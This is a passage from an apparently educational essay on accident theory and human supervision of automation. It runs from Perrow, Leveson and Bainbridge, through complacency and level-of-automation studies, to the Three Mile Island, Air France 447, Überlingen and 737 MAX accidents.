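The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories with the history of American nuclear weapons. He collected near misses in a system with some of the strictest controls, and argued that backups could make a system less safe by adding complexity. Leveson and colleagues place him on Perrow's side but point out that readers can take his evidence either way. No nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident, and the near misses may show that this was luck or that the safeguards worked.

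The number of near misses is not enough to decide between these readings. It would help to know what stopped each incident. An incident counts partly in favour of the safeguards if a lock that engineers had installed to prevent a detonation did so, but much less if somebody happened to walk past and notice the fault.

Accident rates are also hard to interpret. Perrow put nuclear weapons and aircraft in his most dangerous category, systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, and classed manufacturing as simpler and more loosely coupled. But Leveson and colleagues note that airliners have very few accidents, while oil refineries and chemical plants, which belong to manufacturing, have many. A defender can reply that Perrow never predicted frequent accidents, but then a long safe period would hardly count against his theory either.

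When the accident happened, the nuclear industry had too little experience to show that large plants were safe. The course review of *Normal Accidents* puts the total at 500 reactor-years, fewer than 35 of them in plants as large as Three Mile Island. Even after 35 reactor-years without a serious accident, the true rate could still have been as high as one every 12 reactor-years, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

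Perrow acknowledged another weakness, in a footnote that Leveson and colleagues quote. He may have partly inferred each industry's complexity and coupling from a rough idea of how often it had system accidents. If so, the match between his categories and the accidents proves little. Leveson and colleagues suggest classifying individual designs instead of whole industries, using measurements independent of the accident record. Two nuclear stations, for example, can differ greatly in how quickly a fault spreads.

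### Decoupling as an alternative to backups

Dulac and colleagues argue that Perrow was too pessimistic because he considered only one engineering remedy, redundancy. Engineers can also remove a hazard, for example by replacing a dangerous chemical with a harmless one. They can simplify a system, or use connectors of different shapes so that nobody can plug a cable into the wrong socket. Many such measures make a system less complex, and some work even if nobody has predicted how an accident will begin. Lifeboats, for example, are useful whatever makes a ship sink.

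Another remedy is to loosen the coupling. In their view, air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately decoupled it, using separate sectors and wide gaps between aircraft. The designers also reserved different parts of the airspace for different kinds of flight, which prevents many possible conflicts.

This reply weakens Perrow's conclusion without making such systems easy to fix. Decoupling has drawbacks, because wider gaps between aircraft mean fewer can share the same airspace, and a simpler plant may waste energy. The course review of *Normal Accidents* traces the main American reactor designs to submarines, which needed light, responsive machinery, so designers on land could probably choose something slower and more forgiving. But physics limits how far they can go, because every large reactor keeps producing heat for days after it shuts down, and the plant or its operators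 must remove it.

Perrow's claim that accidents are inevitable across an entire industry is therefore not well established. His two properties can still help someone designing a particular plant work out where a fault would spread and how long the operators would have to understand it.

### Safety as a control problem

Investigators have traditionally explained an accident as a chain of events, in which one failure leads to the next. Leveson (2004), in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, argued that this approach works well for simple machinery but leaves out too much in systems with many interactions. The starting point is arbitrary, because an investigator can always add an earlier event, and one who wants to assign blame tends to stop once he finds somebody. At Three Mile Island, the chain could begin with Frederick operating the switch or, equally, with the faulty purifier.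 Water had got into the purifier's valve controls at least twice before, and the owner, Metropolitan Edison, had not corrected the problem.

A chain of failures is also a poor explanation for accidents in which no component fails. Leveson's examples include the losses of the Mars Polar Lander and of Ariane 5, a European rocket, on its first flight. Their components met their specifications, but the designers had misunderstood how the components would affect the whole system. Leveson therefore treats such accidents as inadequate control over how components interact, where the components include people, computers and organisations.

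Anyone controlling a process needs a goal, some means of acting on the process, a model of how it behaves, and feedback about its present state. If one of these is wrong, a competent person or a working computer can give a dangerous command. The decision to cut the injection at Three Mile Island looks like this in those terms:

| What control requires | The operators' situation |
|---|---|
| Goal | They needed to keep the core covered, but their training had made a full pressurizer the more immediate danger. |
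| Means of acting | They could raise or lower the injection at any time, and no safeguard stopped them from lowering it too soon. |
| Model of the process | They believed that a high level in the pressurizer meant plenty of water in the reactor. |
| Feedback | They had no gauge for the water in the reactor vessel and no direct indication that the relief valve was open. |

Cutting the injection would have been sensible if the circuit had really been overfull, but it was unsafe in the state the plant was in. Telling Frederick to be more careful would not have helped much, since he was being careful about the wrong danger. Other remedies follow from the table: a gauge in the reactor vessel, a light wired to the valve itself, training that separates the two meanings of a high level, or an interlock that keeps the injection on until pressure and temperature show that it is safe to stop.

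The same questions apply to the people who supervise the operators. Metropolitan Edison's managers also had a mental model of the plant, in which a leaky relief valve and a hot drain pipe were evidently tolerable. By tolerating the leak, they made the temperature reading less useful to the crew who would later depend on it. Leveson describes a similar pattern before the 1984 gas leak at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, where managers put off maintenance, switched off refrigeration and cut staff, one decision at a time, until almost any small error could start a disaster.

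This method takes effort and does not guarantee that analysts will think of every dangerous command. Its main advantage over Perrow's theory is that it treats an operator's mistake as having causes that designers and managers can change before the next accident.

### What changed in the control room

In response to the accident, according to the NRC, the United States strengthened its requirements for relief valves, emergency water supplies and automatic shutdown, revised operator training and staffing, and then improved the instruments and controls. The NRC also had utilities review their control rooms for faults in human factors, the fit between equipment and the abilities of the people using it. Such faults include a tag that hides a warning light and a light that shows only the command sent to a device, not whether the device responded. Simulators became a much larger part of training,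 so that crews could practise combinations of failures they would rarely see in the plant.

Plants also adopted symptom-based emergency procedures, which start from readings such as pressure and temperature and give the crew steps for keeping the core cool whatever the cause. Under an event-based procedure, operators must first decide what has happened and then turn to the instructions for that event, so a crew that does not realise coolant is escaping will not use the right ones. At Three Mile Island, the pressure kept falling after injection began, while the temperature stayed constant. A procedure based on those two readings could have included an instruction to leave the pumps on and look for the cause afterwards.

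Such a procedure removes much of $t_{\text{understand}}$ from the time the crew needs before its first protective action. It also partly answers Perrow's dilemma, because the centre can prescribe a response without knowing which faults have combined. It still depends on the instruments, and the readings it uses must stay meaningful in an unfamiliar accident, as the pressurizer level at Three Mile Island did not.

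Other reforms concerned the organisations around the plant. When staff at Three Mile Island tried to notify the NRC's regional office, they reached an answering service, and the agency did not learn of the accident until the office opened at 7:45. The NRC now has an operations centre staffed 24 hours a day, and plants must report significant events immediately. At least two NRC inspectors work full time at each plant. The industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to police its own standards, and utilities began to collect and share operating experience. Somebody who will act on a repeated fault, like the one in the water purifier, is now more likely to hear about it. The NRC says the reforms significantly improved safety, which is plausible, though it is assessing its own work.

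### Operators of advanced reactors

The reforms after 1979 aimed to give the supervisor better information and training. Newer American rules also allow designs that do not need a person to step in when something goes wrong. Campbell (2026) reports in *Navigating Nuclear* that on 25 March 2026 the NRC affirmed Part 53, a voluntary alternative to its older licensing rules for commercial reactors. The NRC said in its announcement that the rule would take effect 30 days after publication and give designers and operators more flexibility in how they build and run plants.

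Part 53 still has requirements for staffing, training and human-factors engineering. But the law firm Perkins Coie points to a new category, the "self-reliant-mitigation facility", whose design must meet the safety criteria without relying on any human action to limit the effects of an accident. Such a plant can use "generally licensed reactor operators" instead of operators the NRC has licensed individually.

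The NRC has proposed separate rules, called Part 57, for very small reactors and took comments on them until 15 June 2026. According to the National Law Review's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors*, applicants would have to show that an accident would expose a person at the site boundary to no more than 1 rem of radiation. The reactor could hold no more than 10 metric tons of nuclear fuel material, which also limits the heat that remains after shutdown. The NRC asked for comments on remote and autonomous operation, so the operator might not be on site.

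These rules follow the approach that Dulac and colleagues recommend, since a small reactor that cools itself has slack that Three Mile Island lacked. But a plant that needs no help from its operators may still be vulnerable to their mistakes. At Three Mile Island, the emergency injection started automatically and would probably have protected the core if the crew had left it alone. Designers who don't rely on people to rescue the plant also have to consider what happens if someone with access to the controls, on site or remotely, misreads the plant's condition and switches off the equipment protecting it.

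## Bainbridge's argument and the experiments on monitoring, from 1983

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating a plant can make its operator's job both harder and more important. Managers, designers and regulators had responded to the Three Mile Island accident four years earlier with calls to remove operators from such systems altogether, according to Strauch's 2017 tribute, which borrowed her title. Bainbridge thought that designers who tried this would usually fail and would leave the operator with a worse job.

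### The work that remains

Designers who consider operators unreliable automate as much as they can. But designers make errors too, and operators still have to do whatever the designers could not work out how to automate. Designers who followed the Fitts list gave people the tasks they did well, whereas this approach leaves operators with an arbitrary collection of tasks, perhaps with little support for any of them. The operators' main tasks are to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

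Taking over requires manual skill. When experienced operators move a process to a new level, such as raising a furnace from 300°C to 320°C, they make few adjustments and the temperature climbs smoothly. Novices overshoot, correct too far and overshoot again. Bainbridge pointed out that physical skills deteriorate without use, especially the sense of how much to adjust and when, so an expert who has spent years watching may handle the process like a novice. Airline pilots can lose skill in the same way. If the temperature swings, operators also have trouble telling whether the plant is faulty or they have misjudged an adjustment. They normally take over only when something is wrong, which calls for more skill than usual.

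Knowledge also fades, because people recall most easily what they use often. They learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, and classroom teaching without practice does not replace this. Many supervisors in 1983 had once run their plants by hand, and Bainbridge reported a concern that the new systems depended on skills the next generation would never acquire.

Bainbridge also described knowledge that goes out of date within minutes. Operators who ran a plant by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. They kept in mind their predictions and decisions, such as which tank would need attention next, more than the readings. This is close to what researchers now call situation awareness, which means perceiving and understanding what is happening and projecting what comes next. A supervisor who has to act at once has no time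 to build this up, so $t_{\text{understand}}$ is longer than for someone who was already in control.

Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual. She took this as a sign of how much people value their skill. Running the process manually also gave the operators practice they didn't get in their official job.

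### Checking a computer that decides better

Engineers often install a computer because it decides faster than a person, weighs more factors and applies more exact criteria. Bainbridge concluded that the operator therefore cannot check in real time whether the computer is following its rules correctly, and can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable. The engineers installed the computer because they considered human judgement inadequate, so an operator who disagrees with a decision has little reason to prefer his own.

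This argument is convincing for individual decisions but less so for results. An operator who could not calculate the best setting for 20 valves can still see that a tank is about to overflow. But he must see the bad result in time to reverse it, and automatic control can hide the early signs.

Suppose a tank springs a leak that grows by one litre a second every minute, and an automatic valve can add up to ten litres a second to the normal inflow. For ten minutes the valve makes up the loss, and the level stays constant. By then the leak has reached ten litres a second and the valve is fully open, so the level begins to fall. Someone controlling the tank by hand would probably have noticed that they kept having to open the valve further. For a supervisor watching the level, the automatic controller has added ten minutes to $t_{\text{cue}}$.

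Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to detect unusual movements of this kind and to fail obviously. People tend to perform gradually worse under strain, which engineers usually counted as an advantage over machines that fail abruptly. She advised against designing computers to do the same, because a slow decline is hard for a supervisor to notice.

### Remedies, and a rule for fast failures

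For rare events that need a quick response, she recommended alarms and, if necessary, further alarms to show when the first ones had failed. She added that a mass of flashing red lights confuses people. If the operator has to follow the computer's decisions in detail, the computer should work by methods and at a speed he can follow, even if that is less efficient.

Operators could preserve their skills by running the process by hand for a short period in each shift. Where that isn't feasible, they need a simulator. A primitive simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but operators need a realistic one to develop fast and accurate reactions. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so operators also need practice in using what they know to solve unfamiliar problems. Bainbridge found it odd to train people to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence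 in situations the instructions don't cover. In her view, the most successful automatic systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely intervene.

Her advice on who should respond to a failure depends mainly on time:

| Situation | Response |
|---|---|
| Shutting the process down is simple and cheap. | The automatic system shuts it down. |
| The process can run for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. | The operator can shut it down by hand. |
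| There is less time, but enough for a rehearsed response. | The operator gains time with actions he has practised thoroughly on a realistic simulator. If there are too many for the time available, automatic equipment performs some of them. |
| The failure develops within a few seconds and without warning. | Reliable automatic equipment responds, whatever it costs. |

Bainbridge thought engineers should not build a process if they cannot provide a reliable automatic response to a failure of the last kind and the consequences of that failure would be unacceptable. Perrow reached a similar conclusion about systems with high interactive complexity and tight coupling. Bainbridge's rule is narrower and easier to apply, since engineers can often estimate how fast a particular failure develops but have no agreed way to measure complexity.

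Bainbridge did not think a computer assistant would necessarily help either. In one study she cited, performance was worse with the computer's help, because the operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their work. In another, operators let the computer do most of the work when they had little to do, but overrode it much more often when they were busy, which is when a designer might count on it to relieve them.

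### Watching for rare signals

Bainbridge's doubts about monitoring rested largely on the work of Norman Mackworth, a psychologist who studied British radar operators during the Second World War. In his best-known test, a pointer moved around a blank dial in small steps, about one a second. At irregular intervals, about 12 times in half an hour (roughly one movement in 150), it jumped twice the usual distance, and the watcher had to press a key. A session typically lasted two hours, and watchers missed noticeably more of the double jumps after the first half-hour. Researchers call this fall in detection the vigilance decrement.

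From these studies, Bainbridge concluded that even a highly motivated person cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. This conclusion is somewhat stronger than the evidence supports, since Mackworth's watchers missed more signals as time went on but did not stop detecting them. The difference may not matter much to a designer, because a supervisor who misses one signal in five is not an adequate safeguard if a single missed signal can destroy a plant.

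Requiring people to write down readings is an old way of making them look at the instruments. Bainbridge doubted that it worked, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

### Complacency about reliable automation

Unlike Mackworth's watchers, who had one task and no help, supervisors usually have other work to do and a machine that finds most of the faults for them. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported two experiments on that combination, with 40 people using a simple flight simulator. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) had already described in detail an experiment with 24 people that was probably one of the two.

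The participants tracked a target with a joystick and managed the fuel by hand while a computer monitored four gauges. Sixteen times every ten minutes, a gauge drifted from its normal position. When the computer detected the fault, a red light came on and the computer corrected it within four seconds. When the computer failed to detect it, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the drift and press a key.

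For half the participants, the computer's reliability was constant. It caught 14 of the 16 faults in every ten-minute block for some and 9 of 16 for the rest. For the other half, it alternated between these two rates from block to block. The groups did not differ significantly in the first block, but in every later one the participants whose computer varied in reliability caught significantly more of the faults it missed. Their detection rate exceeded 80 per cent after the fourth block, while the constant-reliability group's stayed low. In the 1993 article, the gap became substantial after about 20 minutes.

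For the last 20 minutes, the experimenters switched off the automatic monitoring entirely. The constant-reliability group improved but did not catch up.

Constant reliability had much the same effect at both rates, although one subgroup had to find two faults in each block and the other seven. A shortage of signals, as in Mackworth's test, therefore does not explain the result. The researchers suggested that people who see a device behave the same way again and again form an early opinion of it and stop testing that opinion. This is automation complacency, or checking an automated system too little because it has usually been right.

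The word "complacency" makes the participants sound lazier than they were. The experimenters had told them to focus on tracking and fuel because the computer would do the monitoring, though they also warned that it was not completely reliable. In the 1993 article, participants whose only task was monitoring detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the computer's reliability varied, so competition for attention was evidently part of the problem.

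Routine results can conceal this kind of complacency. If the automation finds a fraction $r$ of the faults, and the supervisor finds a fraction $h$ of those it misses, together they find

$$D = r + (1-r)h$$

Suppose the automation finds 14 of 16 faults, so that $r$ is 0.875. An attentive supervisor who catches 90 per cent of the rest brings the total to about 99 per cent, and an inattentive one who catches 40 per cent brings it to 92.5 per cent, a difference of one fault in 16. If the automation then stops working, the attentive supervisor misses one or two faults in 16 and the inattentive one misses nine or ten. With automation that finds 99 per cent of faults, the two supervisors' totals would differ by only half a percentage point while it was working, and a manager would have little chance of telling them apart.

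Handing tasks back to people at intervals is a more practical way to apply these findings than making the automation fail more often, which Bainbridge had already rejected because operators would stop trusting it. Parasuraman's group tested this approach in another experiment with 24 young adults. Some participants did a task by hand for ten minutes, left it to the computer for ten and then resumed it, four times over. They performed no worse after taking the task back. While supervising, however, they reported noticing only half of the small deviations built into the automated tracking and a quarter of those in the automated fuel management. Each group had only six people, and ten minutes is too short for a skill to fade, so the experiment provides little evidence about the years of disuse that worried Bainbridge.

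### Out of the loop

Before Bainbridge wrote, Wickens and Kessel, whose work Strauch describes, had found that people who control a process by hand sometimes notice its failures sooner than people who watch a computer control it. One explanation is that people controlling the process feel how it responds to each action, while those watching have only the display.

In 1995, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human specialists, and then made the system fail. Participants with lower situation awareness, or understanding of what was happening, took longer to decide what to do after the failure. The loss of awareness depended strongly on how much control participants had kept, and intermediate levels of automation appeared to preserve awareness best.

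Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. Similarly, a passenger who has ridden to a friend's house ten times may still be unable to drive there, even though she saw every turning, because she never had to choose the route. If this explanation is right, a better display would only partly solve the problem, since a supervisor can look at all the right information without actively processing it.

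This suggests leaving people some of the decisions even when a computer could make them all. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) followed up the idea with several ways of dividing a changing control task between person and computer. The results were more complicated and did not point to a single best level of automation.

### Four stages and a trade-off

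In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed rating four stages of a task separately, in place of the single number on the ten-level scale. The table applies their model to a ship in crowded water, with each row adding one more automated stage:

| Last stage automated | What the computer adds | What the officer still does |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Picks out nearby ships from the radar picture | Judges the danger, chooses a course and steers |
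| Analysing information | Works out which ship will come too close, and when | Chooses a course and steers |
| Selecting an action | Recommends a new course | Accepts or rejects it, and steers |
| Carrying out the action | Steers the ship | Watches and intervenes if necessary |

Each stage can have its own level of automation. At the third stage, for example, the computer might offer several courses of action or only one. A designer can choose a high level for analysis and a low one for decisions.

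In 2014, Wickens, Linda Onnasch and two colleagues used this model to combine 18 experiments. They counted a system as more automated if it had a higher level of automation at some stage or extended to a later stage. They ranked the versions within each experiment by degree of automation and correlated these ranks with the results. A correlation of 1 would mean results always rose with automation, and −1 that they always fell.

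| Measure | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 0.51 |
| Performance after it failed | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 |
| Workload as participants rated it | −0.24 |

More automation was associated with better routine performance and a lighter workload, but also with poorer awareness and a worse response to failure. The workload result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The group called this pattern the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The harm seemed most likely when automation moved from analysing information to selecting an action. In the ship example, the officer would then no longer work out a course herself.

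These correlations give the direction and consistency of an effect, but not its size. A failure that delayed the response by one second could receive the same rank as one that delayed it by a minute. A designer also needs to know how often the automation will fail and how much harm each failure would do. A large improvement in daily work may outweigh a slightly worse response once in ten years, but it may not if one failure can kill hundreds of people.

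### Whether the findings apply to experts

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who had spent many years on realistic simulator studies, doubted that the pattern held outside the laboratory. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they pointed out that only four of the 18 experiments had used anyone other than students, and that in only two of those four were the participants clearly working in their own profession. One of the two, with airline pilots, found better routine performance with more automation. The other, with air traffic controllers, also measured performance after a failure and found no effect on any of the six measures in the meta-analysis. Jamieson and Skraaning thought the pattern might hold for tasks that a student can learn in a few hours, but they saw little evidence of it in complex work.

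Jamieson and Skraaning then studied licensed nuclear crews who carried out realistic procedures in a full control-room simulator, with different amounts of computer support. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), they reported that situation awareness rose with more automation, the opposite of the lumberjack effect. Workload did not fall, and the crews did not respond worse to failures.

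In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA stands for "degree of automation"), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues accepted that their meta-analysis had lacked experts but raised several objections to the new study. A valve in the plant's pressure-relief system did not close, but the computer that guided the crews through the procedures kept working. The experiment therefore could not show what happens when a crew loses its automated help or gets wrong advice from it. It also did not measure routine performance for comparison with performance after the failure.

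They also questioned how the study had measured awareness. The crews had judged which plant readings were important, but an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. With eight crews in each condition, the study might also have missed a real difference. The crews' own ratings did fit the lumberjack effect, since crews reported more trouble staying involved as automation increased. Jamieson and Skraaning had given these ratings little weight because performance had not changed.

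The result is still relevant, although the objection about the valve is a good one. At Three Mile Island, too, a relief valve stuck open while the automatic injection worked as designed. Plant faults are a large part of what supervisors deal with, and the study gives some reason to think that computer support need not make trained crews worse at handling them. It is still unknown how well the same crews would cope with a computer that misled them.

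Laboratory studies could overstate or understate the risk that a supervisor will miss a failure. In most of them, the automation fails at random, so participants cannot learn when to be suspicious. Experts often can, for instance if they know that a sensor is unreliable in heavy rain, and to that extent the experiments probably exaggerate the risk. But most experiments also include several failures in one session, and people usually detect the later ones better than the first. A real supervisor may meet her first serious failure after years of faultless operation, so the laboratory results may be too optimistic.

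The disagreement extends beyond nuclear plants to partly automated cars. Some studies found that automation left drivers with an unsuitable level of mental workload, while others found that the load was about the same as in manual driving. Vasta and Biondi (2025) conducted a meta-analysis, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, because of these mixed results.

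A more direct test of the lumberjack effect would give experienced crews a highly reliable aid for several months and then have it fail once, without warning. The study would be expensive because it would need many crews, since each can be surprised only once. If eight crews were tested and none missed the failure, the true miss rate could still be as high as 31 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level.

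## Airline pilots as supervisors of automation, from the 1980s

Airlines unintentionally run something close to that test. Their crews are experienced, the automation works almost perfectly for years, and when it fails, onboard recorders store what everyone did, second by second.

In the 1980s, airlines began flying aircraft with a flight management system, a computer that follows a route the pilots have entered. It can control direction, height and speed from shortly after take-off until landing. Manufacturers also automated most of the flight engineer's work, so the usual crew fell from three to two. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, described a shift from direct control to supervisory control. For example, pilots had at least five ways to change altitude, with different amounts of automation. They had to know how each worked, choose between them,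 and keep track of which was active.

### Mode error

A mode is a setting that determines how a machine responds to a given input. A mode error occurs when someone does what would be right in one mode while the machine is in another. In one airliner that Sarter and Woods describe, pilots entered the rate of descent and the angle of descent on the same display, and 2,500 feet a minute looked almost the same as 2.5 degrees. At 145 knots (about 270 km/h), an aircraft descending at 2.5 degrees loses about 640 feet a minute. If a pilot approaching a runway at that speed wants 2.5 degrees but the display is set to rate of descent, the aircraft descends at 2,500 feet a minute, almost four times as fast.

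Psychologists first studied mode errors in simple devices such as word processors, which do nothing until the user acts. A flight management system can also change modes by itself, or as a side effect of another command. In 1990, an airliner approaching Bangalore, India, was within 200 feet of its target altitude when the pilot selected a lower one. Selecting it at that point also activated a mode that idled the engines. The crew discovered this 10 seconds before the aircraft hit the ground short of the runway, too late for the engines to recover.

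Sarter and Woods then asked 20 airline pilots to fly a simulated trip with several such traps. When they had to abandon a take-off, 13 did not realise that the automatic throttle was still controlling the engines. Only four handled the automation completely correctly, and one of those said he was just following the standard procedure. Some pilots who got it wrong could describe the modes correctly afterwards, so they had the knowledge but did not use it in time. The researchers chose situations likely to cause trouble, so the results do not show how often pilots make such errors on real flights.

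They recommended fewer modes, displays that show what the automation will do next, and training in choosing between modes. They expected manufacturers to resist reducing the number of modes because customers wanted different options. Fifteen years later, the Flight Safety Foundation (2008) still saw reasons for airlines to work on the problem. One was that new approach procedures depended more on the flight computers.

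### Air France 447: a sudden takeover with bad data

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two copilots at the controls. Ice crystals probably blocked the pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The final report from BEA, the French accident investigation bureau, gives this sequence:

| Time | Event |
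|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | The autopilot disconnects, followed by the automatic thrust control. The copilot in the right seat takes over and pulls the nose up. The speed on the left display drops from about 275 knots to 60. |
| 2:10:16 | The other copilot says that they have lost the speeds. |
| 2:10:36 | The left speed display is correct again, after 29 seconds. The aircraft has climbed to about 37,000 feet and lost about 50 knots. |
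| 2:10:51 | The stall warning begins to sound continuously. The pilot selects maximum thrust and goes on pulling the nose up. |
| 2:11:42 | The captain returns. The aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. The speed readings become invalid and the warning stops, after 54 seconds. |
| About 2:12:17 | The pilot lowers the nose. The speed readings become valid and the warning starts again. |
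| 2:14:28 | The recordings end as the aircraft hits the sea. All 228 people on board die. |

A wing stalls, or loses much of its lift, when it meets the air at too steep an angle, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover. The flight computers normally prevent a stall, but without reliable airspeed readings they switched to a mode called alternate law, which lacked that protection. The copilot who was not flying mentioned alternate law within about 11 seconds, so it is too simple to call the accident, as Scientific American did, a case of mode confusion in which the pilots did not know the protection had gone. The same copilot also told his colleague several times to descend, but neither pilot mentioned the stall, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*.

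The aircraft had been flying steadily with its nose 2.5 degrees up. Holding that angle and leaving the thrust alone would probably have kept the speed safe until the probes cleared. Instead, the pilot raised the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds. AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) quotes BEA's account of the causes, which includes both the inconsistent speed readings and these "inappropriate control inputs". BEA also found that the succession of failure messages on the screen did not help the crew identify the blocked probes or the right procedure.

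The stall warning became less reliable as the situation worsened. Pulling the nose up had silenced it, because the measured speeds fell too low for the computers to accept. Lowering the nose, which was the correct action, set it off again, so a pilot who relied on the warning would have concluded that lowering the nose was a mistake.

Casner estimated that a pilot usually has several minutes to respond. This crew had that long before impact, but only about 46 seconds between the disconnection and the continuous stall warning, and a wrong action in those seconds made every later action harder. The pilot at the controls had 2,936 flying hours, and all three pilots had practised with unreliable airspeed in a simulator during the previous training season. But on long flights, even pilots who fly often do little of it by hand. The pilot at the controls had made 16 landings in 368 hours of flying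 over the previous six months.

### Überlingen: two authorities, opposite orders

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev carrying 69 people and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots were on crossing paths over southern Germany, both at 36,000 feet. The Tupolev's Russian crew received two clear but contradictory instructions, whereas the Air France crew seven years later had too little reliable information.

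Both aircraft had TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that works independently of controllers on the ground. Each aircraft's unit interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft and calculates whether one is about to come too close. It first alerts the crew to the traffic. If the danger continues, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb or descend. The two units coordinate by radio so that one crew receives an instruction to climb and the other to descend. Following an advisory is therefore safe only if the other crew does not make the same manoeuvre.

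The German investigators' report, BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), describes how a controller's orders contradicted those of the collision-avoidance system, TCAS. The controller, in Zurich, noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev crew to descend 43 seconds before impact. Seven seconds later, the Tupolev's TCAS issued an instruction to climb and the Boeing's an instruction to descend. The Boeing's captain obeyed. In the Tupolev, a copilot with no official duties on the flight pointed out the instruction to climb, but the commander replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then repeated his order. He did not know about either TCAS instruction, and he missed the Boeing crew's report of their descent. Both aircraft descended until they collided at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people.

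Either authority would probably have kept them apart if both crews had followed it:

| Boeing crew follows | Tupolev crew follows | Result |
|---|---|---|
| TCAS: descend | TCAS: climb | The aircraft separate. |
| Controller: stay level | Controller: descend | The Tupolev passes about 1,100 feet below. |
| Controller: stay level | TCAS: climb | The aircraft separate. |
| TCAS: descend | Controller: descend | Both descend and collide. |

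The Tupolev's manual prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS advisory, but it also described air traffic control as the basic means of avoiding collisions. The TCAS manufacturer's guide called the system a "back-up" to controllers. A crew could reasonably conclude that the controller had priority.

BFU also looked at why the controller was late. His colleague had gone to rest, a habit that managers had tolerated for years, and he was covering two workstations on different radio frequencies. Maintenance that night had cut off the main telephone lines and removed the visual conflict alert from his radar, which would have warned him about two and a half minutes before the collision. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger on his own screen more than two minutes ahead, but could not get through because the backup line was faulty. Air traffic control is normally a well-decoupled system, but the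 maintenance that night was a common cause that disabled several of its protections.

In October 2002, BFU recommended that pilots follow a TCAS advisory even if the controller says otherwise, unless doing so would be too dangerous. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, adopted that rule in November 2003, according to MiGFlug's *Überlingen*. TCAS is the better guide in the last half-minute before a possible collision, because its units coordinate with each other and the controller cannot see their advisories. But the rule works only if both crews obey it. BFU also wanted a data link to show controllers the advisories automatically, since a busy crew may report theirs late or not at all.

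### The 737 MAX: a design that assumed the right response

In the 737 MAX, the automation itself issued the dangerous command. Boeing had fitted this version of the 737 with larger engines, which tended to push the nose up when the wing met the air at a steep angle. To counter this, Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail. MCAS relied on only one of the two sensors that measured the wing's angle to the air, so a single faulty sensor could activate it.

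Boeing classified this danger as "major", the second-lowest of four severity levels, because it expected pilots to deal with it. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), compared those expectations with preliminary data from two crashes. Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa in March 2019. The crashes killed 346 people.

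| What Boeing assumed | What the crews faced |
|---|---|
| Pilots would readily recognise an unintended movement of the stabiliser. | The control column was already shaking to warn of a stall, and the two pilots' speed and altitude displays disagreed. |
| They would immediately relieve the force on the column by adjusting the stabiliser. | MCAS could move it again five seconds after they stopped. On the Lion Air flight, it did so more than 20 times in six minutes. |
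| They would recognise a runaway stabiliser and follow the memorised procedure. | Neither accident crew did so at the first movement. |
| The response would not need exceptional skill or strength. | The Ethiopian crew switched off the electric controls of the stabiliser, but the aircraft was still out of balance and they had to keep pulling. |

Boeing had tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the stabiliser, but without the other alarms that a faulty sensor would set off. A US House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that Boeing had expected pilots to react within four seconds. A Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012 and had judged the outcome catastrophic.

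The classification contained a demanding assumption about people. Under the usual guidance, a major failure may happen about once in 100,000 flight hours and a catastrophic one only about once in a billion. If a wrong response turns the first into the second, then

$$P_{\text{crash}} = P_{\text{fault}} \times P_{\text{wrong response}}$$

and a fault as frequent as the guidance allows would meet the stricter limit only if crews responded wrongly no more than once in 10,000 times.

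Of the three crews known to have met this fault, one survived. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, the captain switched off the stabiliser's electric controls after several unwanted movements, switched them on again, saw the problem return and switched them off for the rest of the flight. His success showed that crews could do the task, but not that they could do it reliably. The Ethiopian crew had instructions that he did not, because after the first crash the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, had ordered new ones for this fault that told pilots to leave the controls off. The Ethiopian crew discussed the switches and used them, but about half a minute before impact the flight recorder showed electric adjustments that were possible only with the controls on again. MCAS then pushed the nose down once more.

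Bainbridge had wanted a reliable automatic response to failures that develop within seconds. Here an automatic system caused the failure, and protection against it depended on the pilots.

### The FAA's studies of 1996 and 2013

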